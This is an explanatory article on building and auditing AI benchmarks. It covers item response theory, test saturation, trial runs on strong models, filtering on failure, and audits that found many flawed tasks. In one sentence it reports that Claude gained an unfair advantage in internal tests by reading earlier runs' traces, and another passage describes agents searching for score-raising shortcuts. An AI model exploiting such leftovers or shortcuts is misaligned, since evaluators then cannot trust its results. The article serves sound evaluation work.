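Here θ is the test-taker's ability and b is the task's difficulty, measured on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance of passing is one half. The task's discrimination, a, sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. A statistical program estimates these values from a table of which models passed which tasks.

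The curve leads to a measure of how much a task contributes to the estimate of someone's ability, called its information:

information = a²P(1 − P)

A test result carries the most information when P, the probability that the model passes, is one half. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) explains that this is because the result is then hardest to predict. If a model is almost certain to pass, its passing adds little to what the tester already knew.

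For a task that a model solves half the time, P(1 − P) is 0.25. At 95% it is 0.0475, about a fifth as much, and at 99% it is 0.0099, about a twenty-fifth. Information adds up over tasks, so matching 100 tasks that a model passes half the time takes about 530 equally discriminating tasks that it passes 95% of the time, or about 2,500 that it passes 99% of the time. Adding more tasks of the same difficulty is therefore an inefficient way to fix a saturated test.

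The same curve explains why a large improvement may barely change the score. On tasks with a discrimination of 1, a one-unit rise in ability takes a model from passing 50% of them to passing 73%. The same rise takes a model from 95% to 98.1%, or from 99% to 99.6%, which is three more passes on a test of 500 tasks.

The formula squares discrimination, so doubling a task's discrimination quadruples its information when the chance of passing is one half. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) fitted the curves to the results of 29 models. It found that a small number of tasks carried most of the information about a model of middling ability on three safety benchmarks, including WMDP-Bio, a set of questions about hazardous biology. The information was more evenly spread on another benchmark, SimpleSafety.

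A question that is useless for testing the best models may still be useful for weaker ones. Hofmann and colleagues simulated a model improving during training and tracked how informative each HellaSwag question was. The most informative questions were very easy at the start of training and very difficult at the end. They therefore recommend choosing questions to suit each model, as some computerised exams do for students. After each answer, the program updates its estimate of the model's ability and picks the most informative question for that level. This method can find the few useful questions left in a nearly saturated test, but it can't help if none are left.

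Fitting the curves takes a lot of data. Hofmann and colleagues used results from 102 models. The models also have to differ in ability, because if they all pass a task, we can't tell whether it is slightly too easy or far too easy. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) notes that the difficulty estimate then diverges towards infinity.

The problem is worst for the weakest and strongest models, and designers usually care about the strongest. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) compared two ways of calculating how informative each task is, one that treats each difficulty estimate as exact and one that averages over the plausible values. For a model at the 75th percentile of ability, the two rankings of tasks had a correlation of −0.40, so tasks that looked informative by one method tended to look uninformative by the other. A designer who deletes tasks based on a single estimate of their difficulty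 may delete the wrong ones.

Someone with results from only five models can't fit these curves, but can count the tasks on which the five disagree. Tasks that all five pass or all five fail don't affect their ranking. If a test has 500 tasks and the leading models disagree on 30, those 30 determine the ranking and should be read carefully. Tasks that weaker models pass and stronger ones fail especially need checking, since Hofmann and colleagues found that many tasks with low discrimination had wrong answer keys.

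A well-chosen subset of a benchmark's tasks can separate models more reliably than the full set. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper from Ai2, a research institute that trains open models, compares how far apart a benchmark puts different models with how much one model's score fluctuates near the end of its training. Ai2 found that 16 of the 57 subjects in MMLU, a large benchmark of exam questions, gave a better ratio of spread to fluctuation than all 57 together. Using only those 16 also cut the error in predicting a larger model's score from smaller ones by 32%. Ai2 ranked the subjects by the results of small models, which it trains to choose designs for its large ones, so different subjects may be best for comparing the strongest models.

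### Putting different tests on one scale

A designer who replaces a saturated test can't directly compare new results with earlier ones, because 60% on the new test may be better than 95% on the old one. Item response theory offers a way to compare them. Its curve for the chance of passing a single task can also describe the average score on a whole test.

Suppose model A scores 90% on an old test, and model B scores 98% on it and 50% on a new one. Model C scores 88% on the new test and never took the old one. If both tests' curves have a slope of 1, the difference between 90% and 98% puts B 1.7 units of ability above A, and the difference between 50% and 88% puts C 2.0 units above B. C is therefore 3.7 units above A, although A and C have no test in common.

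This works only because B took both tests. One shared model is enough to place the new test's difficulty on the old scale, but estimating the steepness of its curve requires at least two. The shared models also shouldn't score near the top of the old test. If B had scored 99% there instead of 98%, its estimated ability would have been 0.7 units higher, and so would the new test's difficulty and model C's ability. Near 50%, one percentage point changes the estimate by only 0.04 units. A designer should therefore collect the shared results before the old test saturates.

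Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used this method on 179 models and 38 benchmarks in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. To make sure the tests overlapped, they left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so they fixed both with one benchmark, WinoGrande, a set of commonsense questions. On this scale, the original GPT-4 is at 1.60 and GPT-5 is at 2.65.

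This work is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI now calculates from 41 benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Interpreting ECI* explains that the index exists because single benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years. The current version also uses Bayesian modelling to include the uncertainty in each estimate.

The curves also help in designing a new test. A steep curve means the tasks are similarly difficult, so models go from failing most of them to solving most of them within a small range of ability. Epoch AI expects such benchmarks to saturate quickly, while those with flatter curves separate models over a wider range. Mixing easy and hard tasks therefore keeps a test useful for longer, but fewer of its tasks are informative about any one model.

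The method is weakest for new and difficult tests. If nearly every model scores close to zero, it is difficult to tell whether a test is hard or extremely hard. Ho and colleagues think they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. Many of their scores also come from outside sources that used different harnesses for different models, so some of the apparent differences in ability may be due to the set-up.

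A more basic objection is that one number can't describe a model's abilities. Ho and colleagues accept this and chose a single number for simplicity. In their results, Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which includes images, while several Gemini models did the opposite. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* uses four abilities instead of one, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for models. More axes don't always help. Hofmann and colleagues got worse results both from statistical models with several abilities and from one scale for all their benchmarks, so they fitted each benchmark separately. A combined index is useful for following general progress over years, but someone choosing a model for programming should look at programming tests.

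An employer can link two versions of a hiring test by including some of the old tasks in the new version. These shared tasks serve the same purpose as shared models, provided that the tasks haven't leaked and candidates work under the same rules. Few companies have enough candidates to fit the curves well, so pooling results from several hiring rounds can help.

### Warning signs for a small team

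A team with one product and a few dozen test tasks usually can't fit any of these curves. Anthropic recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks from real failures, since early changes tend to have large effects that show up even in a small test. As the product gets better, improvements get smaller and the same test can no longer detect them.

Suppose the current model passes 45 of 50 tasks and a new one passes all 50. The results differ on five tasks, which only the new one passes. If the models were equally good, each of those differences would be like a coin toss, and five tosses all land the same way about 6% of the time (1 in 16). Even a perfect score is therefore not a statistically significant improvement at the usual 95% level. A team whose model already passes 90% of 50 tasks needs a harder or larger set to compare new models.

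The gap between the best models' scores usually shrinks before it disappears, so it helps to record the gap with each new model release. If it falls from ten points to four to two, the team has reason to start on new tasks, even if the top score is still well below 100%. The team should use the same harness each time, or it can mistake the effect of a different set-up for a real change in the gap.

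Another sign is that the models' ranking changes from run to run. Anthropic advises running each task several times. If two models swap places between runs, the team should treat them as tied and choose on price or speed. Repeating the test reduces this variation but doesn't make up for having too few tasks.

Repeated runs can also reveal differences that don't show up in a single run. Anthropic describes a stricter score that counts a task only if the model passes it in every run. Over ten runs, a model that passes each task 95% of the time will score about 60%, and one that passes each task 99% of the time will score about 90%, so a gap of four points grows to about thirty. This works only if the failures are random, because a model that always fails the same 5% of tasks will still score 95%.

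The most telling sign that a test no longer separates models is that people who use a new model find it much better, but its score has barely moved. Anthropic gives the example of Qodo, a startup that makes code review software and was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5. Its tests gave the model a single attempt at writing code, so they missed the gains on longer and more complex tasks. Qodo then built a test in which the model works as an agent over many steps, which showed the progress much more clearly. Anthropic, which sells the model, gives no scores, so the size of the gain is unknown. Qodo's old tests may not have been near their ceiling. They measured a different kind of work, and harder tasks of the same kind might also have missed the improvement.

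## Trying a draft on the strongest model to find where it fails

A test designer can save weeks of work by giving an early draft to the strongest model available. If the model passes easily, the draft is hardly worth polishing. If it fails, the designer has to find out why, because many failures come from flaws in the test or the set-up and disappear once someone fixes those flaws.

### Running the draft

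Designers at an AI company can try the draft on a pre-release model, and everyone else has to use the best public one. The model should get at least the time and tools that test-takers will have. For a hiring test, it should run in the coding agent a candidate would probably use, with internet access if candidates have it.

One run is not enough to show that a model can't solve a task. If a model succeeds in 20% of its attempts, five runs will all fail about a third of the time, and the designer may think the task is too hard for it. But a candidate who lets the model try ten times has an 89% chance of getting a solution. Each run also has to start from a clean copy of the task. In some of its internal tests, Anthropic noticed that Claude had gained an unfair advantage by reading traces of earlier runs in the project's version history.

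Plotting the score against time helps. Suppose the games company with the tower-building test drafts a new version in which the simulator adds wind. The model gets five runs of three hours, and in each one the tower reaches 70 storeys after about 40 minutes and grows no further. If the curves were still rising at the end, the model would need more time. Since they are flat, the designer reads the transcripts from the 40th minute onwards. In three runs the model rules out a higher tower because of the wind and spends the rest of its time tidying the code. In the other two it tries a wider base, but the tower falls over, so widening the base is the first step it can't get past.

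The designer then checks whether the failure lasts, changing one thing at a time. They first give the model a larger thinking budget (more text in which to reason before answering), then a better harness, then a hint. Hints should start weak, such as "A tower of 100 storeys is possible", which doesn't describe the method. If that is enough, any candidate could get the model to pass by typing the same sentence. If the model succeeds only after someone explains how to build the base, the test still rewards candidates who can work that out for themselves.

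In Hume's trials at Anthropic, Claude did better after each of these three changes.

More thinking doesn't always help much. Snorkel AI, which publishes coding benchmarks, lists two results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a test of code quality. Under the strictest scoring, the model solved 14.8% of the steps at medium effort and 16.3% at extra-high effort, for about three times the cost. The difference is only three steps out of 196, and the two runs used different versions of the harness. If a model still fails a task after such an increase in effort, the cause is more likely to be a missing ability or a flawed task.

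The next version of the test can also start at the step where the model got stuck, as Anthropic's second hiring test did.

### What a failure can mean

A failed run has five common causes, and the transcript usually gives some sign of which one is at work.

| Cause | What the transcript shows | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Missing ability | Several runs get stuck at the same step and keep returning to ideas that don't work | More time, a better harness and weak hints make no difference |
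| Too little time | The model is making progress when the run ends | A longer run gets further |
| Stopping early | The model declares the work finished, or a better result impossible, with time left | A bare statement that a better result exists gets it moving |
| Unclear instructions | Different runs make different but reasonable assumptions | Someone new to the task gets confused at the same point |
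| Faulty grader | The result looks right, but the grader rejects it | An expert marks the result by hand |

A failure that looks like the model's fault can come from a flaw in the task. Anthropic reports that METR, a research organisation that measures how long a task AI agents can complete, found that several of its own tasks told the agent to reach a certain score but required a higher one to pass. Claude models followed the instructions and failed, while models that ignored the stated goal got better results. In a transcript, the failure would look like the model stopping early, and a designer would find the real cause only by comparing the instructions with the grader.

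A missing detail can cause the same problem. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work at a computer's command line, required a script but didn't specify where to save it. The checks covered only one location, so an agent could write a correct script, save it elsewhere, and fail.

Anthropic advises that a task is usually broken if a leading model fails it on every one of many attempts, such as 100. If a model fails 100 times out of 100, its true success rate is probably below 3%, but after ten failures out of ten, it could still be as high as 26%.

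This advice is awkward for someone looking for tasks that models can't do, since a good hard task and a broken one both produce a score of zero. A reference solution helps tell them apart because it proves that the task has a solution and that the grader accepts it. But the designer who wrote it already knew what the grader checks for, so a better test is to have an expert who hasn't seen the solution work from the instructions alone. Anthropic's standard is that two experts should independently agree on whether an answer passes.

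### How much a weak set-up can hide

Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench went from 42% to 95%, and *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* explains how much each change contributed. The benchmark's makers first ran the model in CORE-Agent, their own harness, which they used with many models to make comparisons fair. When they switched to Claude Code, the score rose to 78%. The rest of the gain came from checking failures by hand. They accepted answers to eight tasks that the grader had rejected, and dropped one task because its data was no longer online.

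The better harness also cost less to run. The benchmark's leaderboard, *CORE-Bench Hard*, lists $87 for the Claude Code run, and $153 and $169 for two runs of the same model that scored 42%.

The older Claude Opus 4.1, however, did worse in Claude Code, scoring 42% compared with 51% in CORE-Agent. The makers don't know why the newer model gained so much. Anthropic may have tuned it to work well with Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered a stronger one. Either way, a draft is worth trying in at least two harnesses, including the one from the model's developer.

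The grading errors were hard to see when the benchmark was built, because the best agents then solved about 20% of it. The makers had run each task three times by hand and used the spread of the results to set how far an answer could deviate. Where all three runs gave the same number, the spread was zero, so the grader rejected answers that differed only by rounding. Opus 4.5 also often used a correct method that the makers hadn't expected. A designer who tries a draft only on weak models may never see such errors.

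There is still reason for some caution about the 95%, because the leaderboard gives a hand-checked score only for this entry. The other models might also score higher if someone checked their failures.

A weak harness can also exaggerate the differences between models. The Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, tested three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a model from 2026, on a benchmark of programming tasks in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. In a harness with only a command line, the full model scored 50.5% and the smallest, nano, scored 37.4%. In Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, they scored 54.7% and 52.1%, so the gap shrank from 13 points to less than three. Someone who had used only the command-line harness would have thought the tasks were too hard for small models.

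Language models used as graders add another source of error, because they can judge the same answer differently each time. Snorkel AI's Senior SWE-Bench calls a solution "tasteful" only if it meets several conditions, including being less than twice as long as the reference solution. Luu's *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7* describes a task whose reference solution changes a single line. Claude Opus 4.7 made what looks like the same change but spread it over several lines for readability, and its solution failed.

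Luu also had a coding agent regrade existing solutions by two models, ten times for each set-up. The verdict on taste differed from the official one 23% of the time, although the solutions hadn't changed. Fewer than half as many solutions counted as tasteful when the grader was GPT-5.6 Sol instead of Claude Sonnet 4.6. These figures come from one person's experiment on two models, but the check requires few resources, and a designer can do it before deciding that a model has failed.

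### Letting a model look for weak points

Finding a model's weak points by hand takes a long time, but another model can do part of the search. Li, Kaiyom and colleagues (2024) built an early system for this, *AutoBencher*, in which GPT-4 writes the questions and a second model answers them.

The designer first states in numbers what a good test is. For tests of knowledge, a topic has to be important enough that its Wikipedia article has at least 500,000 views. Three further measures decide how good the test is:

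- Difficulty is the error rate of the best model, so a test on which the best model scores 70% has a difficulty of 0.3.
- Separability is the average distance between the models' scores and their mean.
- Novelty is 1 minus the correlation between the models' actual ranking and the ranking that older benchmarks would predict.

The system searches for the topic that maximizes novelty + difficulty + 10 × separability. Separability gets the extra weight because its values are much smaller than those of the other two.

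The search runs in rounds. GPT-4 proposes five topics, and the system removes the unimportant ones. For each remaining topic, GPT-4 uses the relevant Wikipedia articles to write 50 questions with answers. The second model has to answer without the articles, so GPT-4 can set questions that it couldn't have answered from memory itself. The system gives GPT-4 the score for each topic before GPT-4 proposes the next five. If the second model got 90% on the Second World War and 70% on the history of science, the next proposals can move towards the history of science. After eight rounds, the system compares all the topics on the full formula and writes a larger test on the best one. A run costs about $15.

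On history questions, the best model got 10% wrong on existing tests written by people and 44% wrong on the generated ones. When GPT-4 didn't see the earlier scores, the error rate on generated questions was 26%, so the feedback between rounds made a large difference. The search also found surprising gaps. Google's Gemini Pro ranked about sixth on the existing economics tests but 16th on questions about Fordism, the mass-production system named after Henry Ford.

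Some questions may seem difficult only because they are flawed. Human reviewers found that 5% of the generated answers were wrong overall, and 6.7% were wrong in history. A wrong answer key lowers a model's score just as a hard question does, so a search for low scores can favour bad questions. One of the published examples asks what a carbon ratio is "below normal", which makes little sense to anyone who hasn't read the article.

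Song, Ding and colleagues search near earlier failures instead of asking a model for topics in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (2025). Their system starts with 40 random passages from Wikipedia and has GPT-4o write questions about each. If the tested model gets more than half of the questions on a passage wrong, the system looks for passages with a similar meaning. It stops searching from a passage when the passages it led to are easy for the model.

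The eight tested models got 38% of the questions wrong on average, compared with 30% of the same number of AutoBencher questions, and each error cost about a ninth as much to find. Reviewers approved all 1,000 questions they sampled, but they checked that the source passage contained the answer, so they could have missed questions that are unclear without the passage.

*ProbeLLM* (2026) uses a tree search that divides its attempts between areas that have already produced errors and areas it has hardly explored. It groups individual errors into recurring kinds of failure. A description such as "loses track of units in long calculations" would be more useful for writing new tasks than a list of 50 separate errors. For a hiring test, a gap in factual knowledge is of little use, because a candidate or an agent with internet access can look the fact up.

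The quality of a test also depends on which model writes the questions. In *BenchBench*, Zheng, Luo and colleagues (2026) had six to eight models write tests in each of several subjects, including medicine and mathematics. About 11% of the 16,669 questions failed the quality checks, with rates ranging from 3.5% for GPT-5 mini to 14.1% for a Qwen3 model. Models that wrote more faulty questions also tended to write tests that separated other models less well (a correlation of −0.62). But with only six models in that comparison, chance alone would produce a correlation at least that strong about one time in five. Skill at answering questions was only loosely related to skill at writing them (a correlation of 0.37), so the strongest model may not be the best at drafting a test.

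Designers can also use a model to look for shortcuts in a finished draft. In *What does your benchmark actually measure?*, Shashwat Goel (2026) advises designers to imagine a model trained to score 90% on the test and ask what it still couldn't do. His example is PostTrainBench, where an agent has ten hours and one AI chip to improve a small model. The best agents mostly find a strong model's published reasoning and train the small model to imitate it. That raises the score, but it wouldn't help a developer whose own model is already the strongest.

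Goel suggests giving the test's code and data to a coding agent and asking how it would raise the score. When he did this with Codex, what it found led his team to rethink the whole evaluation. He doesn't describe the shortcut, and one success isn't enough to tell how often such a search works, but it takes little effort to try. Another easy check is to remove something the task should require. Goel notes that models can answer at least half of MMMU Pro, a benchmark of questions about images, without seeing the images. An agent can miss a shortcut, so people have to review the tasks as well. Cognition's *Introducing FrontierCode* describes a coding benchmark that went through both adversarial testing and a manual review of every task. Its authors spent more than 40 hours on each task.

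### When the test favours its author

A model that helps write a test may write one that favors it. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, tested this on translation into English from four languages with little training data, including Bemba and Aymara. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 each wrote 200 texts per language, and all three translated them. Each model ranked itself first when it both wrote and graded the test. On average, the models placed themselves 0.26 to 0.55 ranks higher than the other two placed them. When a separate program did the grading, the advantage was only 0.09 to 0.24 ranks.

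Xu and colleagues think each model tends to repeat certain wording in the texts it writes, which makes those texts easier for it to translate. They expect this effect to be weaker in languages the models handle well. Zheng and colleagues, whose questions were in English and Chinese, found that models had only a modest advantage overall on tests written by their own family. *Silencer* (2025) reports that some models score lower than they should on model-written tests in general. A designer can reduce the risk by using models from several developers to write the draft and by having a program or people do the grading.

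### The next model

A trial shows where one model fails today. Song and colleagues found that most models did well on the questions their search had identified as hard for GPT-4o, so at least some of those weaknesses were specific to GPT-4o. Even a weakness that all current models share may not last. When the CORE-Bench team published its first results for Opus 4.5, the best score in its harness was 51%. About a week later, the team declared the benchmark solved.

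Designers without a pre-release model can roughly estimate how the next model will perform by giving today's best model far more help than test-takers will have: many more hours, dozens of attempts with only the best one counted, and the best harness they can find. Extra time can make up for a weaker model, as it did in Anthropic's hiring test. If today's model passes the draft with this help, the next one may well pass it under normal conditions. A failure is weaker evidence that the next model will also fail, because a new model may find an idea that the old one would have missed however long it worked.

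The designer should keep the harness, instructions and hints from the trial so that the team can repeat it the day a new model comes out.

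## Keeping only the tasks a model fails, and the errors this brings in

The easiest way to make a draft test harder is to run a model on it and drop the tasks the model passes. This method, called filtering on failure, is popular because nobody has to write harder tasks. But besides hard tasks, a model also fails some that it usually solves, some that have a faulty answer key or grader, and some that other models solve easily.

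### Why designers filter

Designers keep only the tasks that models fail so that later models have room to improve. Epoch AI's interview with Greg Burnham opens with the estimate that most benchmarks saturate within months, and really good ones in a year or two. Ofir Press, who co-created SWE-bench (the larger benchmark from which OpenAI made SWE-bench Verified), therefore advises designers to start with scores of 0.1% to 10%. According to El Filali and Bedar's summary of his advice, a benchmark is already dead if the best model scores 80% on it at launch. Press even suggests aiming for "-200%". Scores can't be negative, so this means that models should be so far from their first correct answer that they could improve several times over and still score zero.

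A designer can rank two top models that score 5% and 10% on a 500-task test, because their scores differ by 25 tasks. But if the best models all score zero, the test can't distinguish between models until a later one solves a few tasks.

Konwinski (2024), in *ai benchmarks should be like unit tests*, gives another reason to want low scores. Programmers often write an automatic check for a feature before building it, then work until the check passes. Konwinski similarly wants benchmarks that today's best models fail, to direct research towards the skills those models lack. His example was SWE-bench, where the best system then scored 12.5% and the second-best 3.8%.

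Filtering also suits small private tests. ezyang (2025), a programmer who keeps a benchmark of tasks from his own work, adds a task only if a leading model has failed it. He doesn't mind if the benchmark saturates, because that means models have become better at what he needs. Hume similarly started the third version of Anthropic's hiring test from a puzzle that Claude Opus 4.5 had failed.

### How Humanity's Last Exam screened its questions

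Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) describe filtering on a much larger scale in *Humanity's Last Exam*. Their benchmark has 2,500 public questions in over a hundred subjects, written when leading models already scored above 90% on MMLU. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed questions, partly for a share of $500,000 in prizes. The 50 best questions earned $5,000 each, and the next 500 earned $500 each.

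Contributors had to try each question on several leading models before submitting it. A question with an exact answer went forward only if the models got it wrong, and a multiple-choice question went forward if they did worse on average than random guessing. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and the models failed about 13,000 questions. Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped the contributors improve their questions, and the organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set. They kept some questions private to check later whether developers had tuned their models to the public ones.

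The number of attempts matters because a contributor could change a question and try again. Phan and colleagues encouraged contributors to do this when a model had reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, for example by adding more answer options. Extra options make lucky guesses rarer, but each new attempt gives the question another chance to pass the screening. If there is a 20% chance that every model misses a question on a given attempt, the question has a 49% chance of passing within three attempts, even if the changes make it no harder.

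Phan and colleagues ran eight models on the finished benchmark, and all scored above zero, from 2.7% for GPT-4o to 13.4% for o3-mini. They attribute these scores to noise, since a model can guess right on one run and wrong on the next. They kept the questions that models sometimes guess correctly, and they warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

### Tasks the model missed by chance

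In a hypothetical draft of 1,000 tasks, the model almost always solves 600, solves 200 about half the time, and almost never solves the other 200. The table shows how many tasks remain, on average, if the designer keeps only those the model fails once, or only those it fails four times in a row.

| Chance of solving each task | Tasks in the draft | Left after one failure | Left after four failures |
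|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 600 | 30 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 200 | 100 | 12 |
| 0.05 | 200 | 190 | 163 |
| All tasks | 1,000 | 320 | 175 |
| Same model's score on a new run | 68% | 27.5% | 8% |

Keeping only the tasks the model failed once leaves 320 tasks, and the model solves 130 of these at least half the time. It scores zero on the run used for filtering, because the designer kept only its failures. On the next run it scores 27.5%, although neither the model nor the tasks have changed. Requiring four failures removes most of the tasks it failed by chance, and the score on a new run falls to 8%.

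If the designer publishes the old model's score of zero on the 320 tasks it failed, later models will seem to improve faster than they do. Suppose a new model raises the three chances of success to 0.98, 0.7 and 0.1. It scores 75% on the full draft, up from 68%, and 37% on the 320 tasks. That looks like a gain of 37 points over the published zero, but the old model would have scored 27.5% on a fresh run of those tasks, so the real gain on them is under ten points.

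Goel makes the same argument with a simpler example. A designer runs a leading model on a set of tasks and keeps only the 30% it gets wrong, so that model scores 0% at launch. If tasks are independent draws and different models' errors are unrelated, a new model that is no better should score 70%. Goel admits that these assumptions don't hold in practice, because many of the discarded tasks may really have been easier for current models. His example describes the extreme case, where chance alone determines which tasks a model fails. Repeated runs wouldn't help in that case. Keeping only the tasks the model fails four times in a row would leave less than 1% of the original set, and the model would still solve 70% of those on the next run.

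In a real draft benchmark, a model's failures come partly from chance and partly from tasks that are consistently too hard for it. A designer can find out how much each contributes by running the same model again on the tasks the filter kept. A score near zero means that the failures are stable, while a score near the model's original one means that the filter mostly kept tasks the model had failed by chance.

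### Flawed tasks that survive the filter

A model usually fails a task if the grader rejects correct solutions. Filtering therefore keeps almost all such tasks while it removes most of the sound ones. If f is the share of flawed tasks in the draft and s is the share of sound tasks that the model solves, then

flawed share after filtering = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − s))

This assumes that the model fails every flawed task. The table applies the formula to a draft of 1,000 tasks, of which 50 are flawed.

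| Sound tasks the model solves | Sound tasks left | Flawed tasks left | Flawed share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 475 | 50 | 10% |
| 80% | 190 | 50 | 21% |
| 95% | about 48 | 50 | 51% |
| 99% | about 10 | 50 | 84% |

A better model filters out more tasks, but flawed tasks make up a larger share of those that remain. Repeated runs have the same effect, because they remove tasks the model failed only by chance and keep every flawed one. If the designer adds 50 flawed tasks to the 1,000 in the earlier example, the flawed tasks make up 14% of what is left after one failure and 22% after four.

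The same thing can happen to an old benchmark without any filtering. As models solve more of the sound tasks, flawed tasks make up a larger share of the failures. In *Successful language model evals*, Wei recalls that when GPT-4 got a question wrong on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with reference answers, the answer key was more likely to be at fault than the model.

### What audits have found

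Many of the tasks that a strong model fails can be flawed, as OpenAI found when it audited SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI ran its o3 model 64 times on the benchmark's 500 tasks and selected the 138 that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers reviewed each of these tasks, and another team checked every flaw they reported. The reviewers found serious flaws in at least 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82.

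In 49 of these, the hidden checks required a detail missing from the instructions. One task was to change a tool that draws diagrams of code, and its checks required a function called "get_annotation", so a working solution that used any other name would fail. In another 26, the checks tested extra features. One task described a single bug in a mathematics library, but its checks came from a change that had fixed three, so models fixed the described bug and still failed.

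The 59.4% applies only to tasks that o3 had trouble with. The 82 flawed tasks are about 16% of the whole benchmark, and this is a minimum because the engineers didn't review 362 of the tasks.

Brand and Denain (2025) had earlier given a much lower estimate, that 5% to 10% of tasks were flawed, in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for Epoch AI. They found 85 tasks that none of the five leading systems had solved, checked 40 by hand, and judged 14 invalid, or 35%. If the same rate holds for all 85, about 6% of the benchmark is invalid. If it also holds for tasks that only one or two of the systems had solved, the figure is 10%.

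The estimates differ partly because OpenAI looked at more tasks and partly because its reviewers judged a larger share of them flawed. At OpenAI's rate, the 85 unsolved tasks alone would have contained about 50 flawed ones, or 10% of the benchmark. A sample of 40 is small, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 35% and 59.4%. OpenAI's estimate is probably better, since it used more reviewers and checked their findings. OpenAI has an interest in how its models' failures look, but the same investigation found that its own GPT-5.2 had seen some of the solutions. Epoch AI's current page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, labels it "Flawed" but still repeats the 5–10% estimate.

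The flaws also survived a careful review. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented the set as a more reliable, human-validated version of SWE-bench. Three experts had independently reviewed each of 1,699 tasks, and OpenAI kept 500. In Latent Space's *The End of SWE-Bench Verified*, Mia Glaese, who worked on the original set, says that three reviews per task were necessary and that perhaps they should have done more. Her colleague Olivia Watkins adds that a flaw is much easier to find with a strong model's best attempt to compare against the checks. Reviewers in 2024 had only weaker models' attempts.

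Models can pass some flawed tasks. GPT-5.2 passed 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, probably because it had memorized the original fixes. If a model suddenly solves tasks that every earlier model failed, the designer should check for memorization before reporting progress.

OpenAI next recommended SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, and then audited that too. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, OpenAI used an automatic filter to flag 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents examined these in detail, and a researcher who read their findings judged 200 broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers per task also reviewed the 286 and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The 30% is a share of the whole benchmark, so it is comparable to the 16% for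 SWE-bench Verified, not the 59.4%.

The best score on SWE-bench Pro had by then reached 80.3%, so the leading model failed fewer than 20% of the tasks even though about 30% were broken. Some broken tasks are too easy, because their checks cover so little that an incomplete solution passes. The engineers named this as the main flaw in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The model must also have passed some tasks whose instructions left out requirements, either by guessing the requirements or by remembering the published code. Keeping only the tasks a model fails would remove the broken tasks that are too easy but keep most of those that are too hard.

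Benchmarks without code have similar problems. Epoch AI's June 2026 update of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, addressed errors in 42% of the problems, though some of those errors may not have affected the grading. Surge AI claims in *Human Evals vs. Academic Benchmarks* that 30% of the chemistry and biology answers in Humanity's Last Exam are likely wrong. Surge AI sells evaluation by people and presents it as a better alternative to such benchmarks, so its figure calls for some caution. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that experts disagree about some answers. A model can therefore lose a mark for giving an answer that some experts consider correct.

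### Bias against the model used as the filter

Even if every task is sound and every result is stable, keeping only the tasks that one model fails can distort a comparison between models. Suppose two equally good models, A and B, each solve 700 of 1,000 tasks, including 600 that both solve. If the designer keeps only the 300 tasks that A fails, B solves 100 of them, so A scores 0% on the new test and B scores 33%. Keeping only the tasks that B fails would reverse the result.

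A company that filters a benchmark on a rival's failures will tend to get one that favors its own model, whether or not it intends to. An employer who filters a hiring test on one model's failures has a related problem, because a candidate can use a different model. In the example, a candidate with B could get a third of the answers without doing any work.

The size of this bias depends on how much the models' weaknesses overlap, and Song and colleagues found that at least some of GPT-4o's weaknesses were specific to it. The results for Humanity's Last Exam are harder to interpret. DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini had the two highest scores, 8.5% and 13.4%. Both came out at about the same time as the benchmark and were probably too new to be used in screening its questions. This could have raised their scores, but both were also strong reasoning models, and Phan and colleagues tested them only on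 the questions without images.

Using several models as filters makes the comparison fairer but doesn't remove the bias. If the designer keeps only tasks that both A and B fail, 200 remain and both models score zero. A third model that is no better than either will probably solve some of them, and so look like an advance. The joint filter also removes all 200 tasks that only one of A and B solves, which are the only tasks that could show a difference between them.

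### How low the first score should be

Goel objects to making a low launch score the target, not to hard benchmarks themselves. A designer can lower the score without making the test a better measure of the ability. If a benchmark's low score came partly from chance, later scores will rise faster than ability, and people who see this often enough will stop paying attention to large gains.

All-or-nothing scoring can produce low scores even without filtering. *Is ProgramBench Impossible?* points to it as a reason models scored zero on a programming benchmark, where a solution fails a task if it fails any of the task's many automatic checks. If a task has 100 independent checks and a model passes each with a probability of 97%, it passes the whole task about 5% of the time. At 99% per check it passes about 37% of the time, and at 99.9% about 90%. The score therefore stays near zero and then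 rises sharply, even though the model's work improves gradually. The discussion also raises the question of how people would do on the benchmark, since a model's zero means much less if skilled programmers would also score zero.

A low first score doesn't guarantee a long life either. On SWE-bench Pro, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

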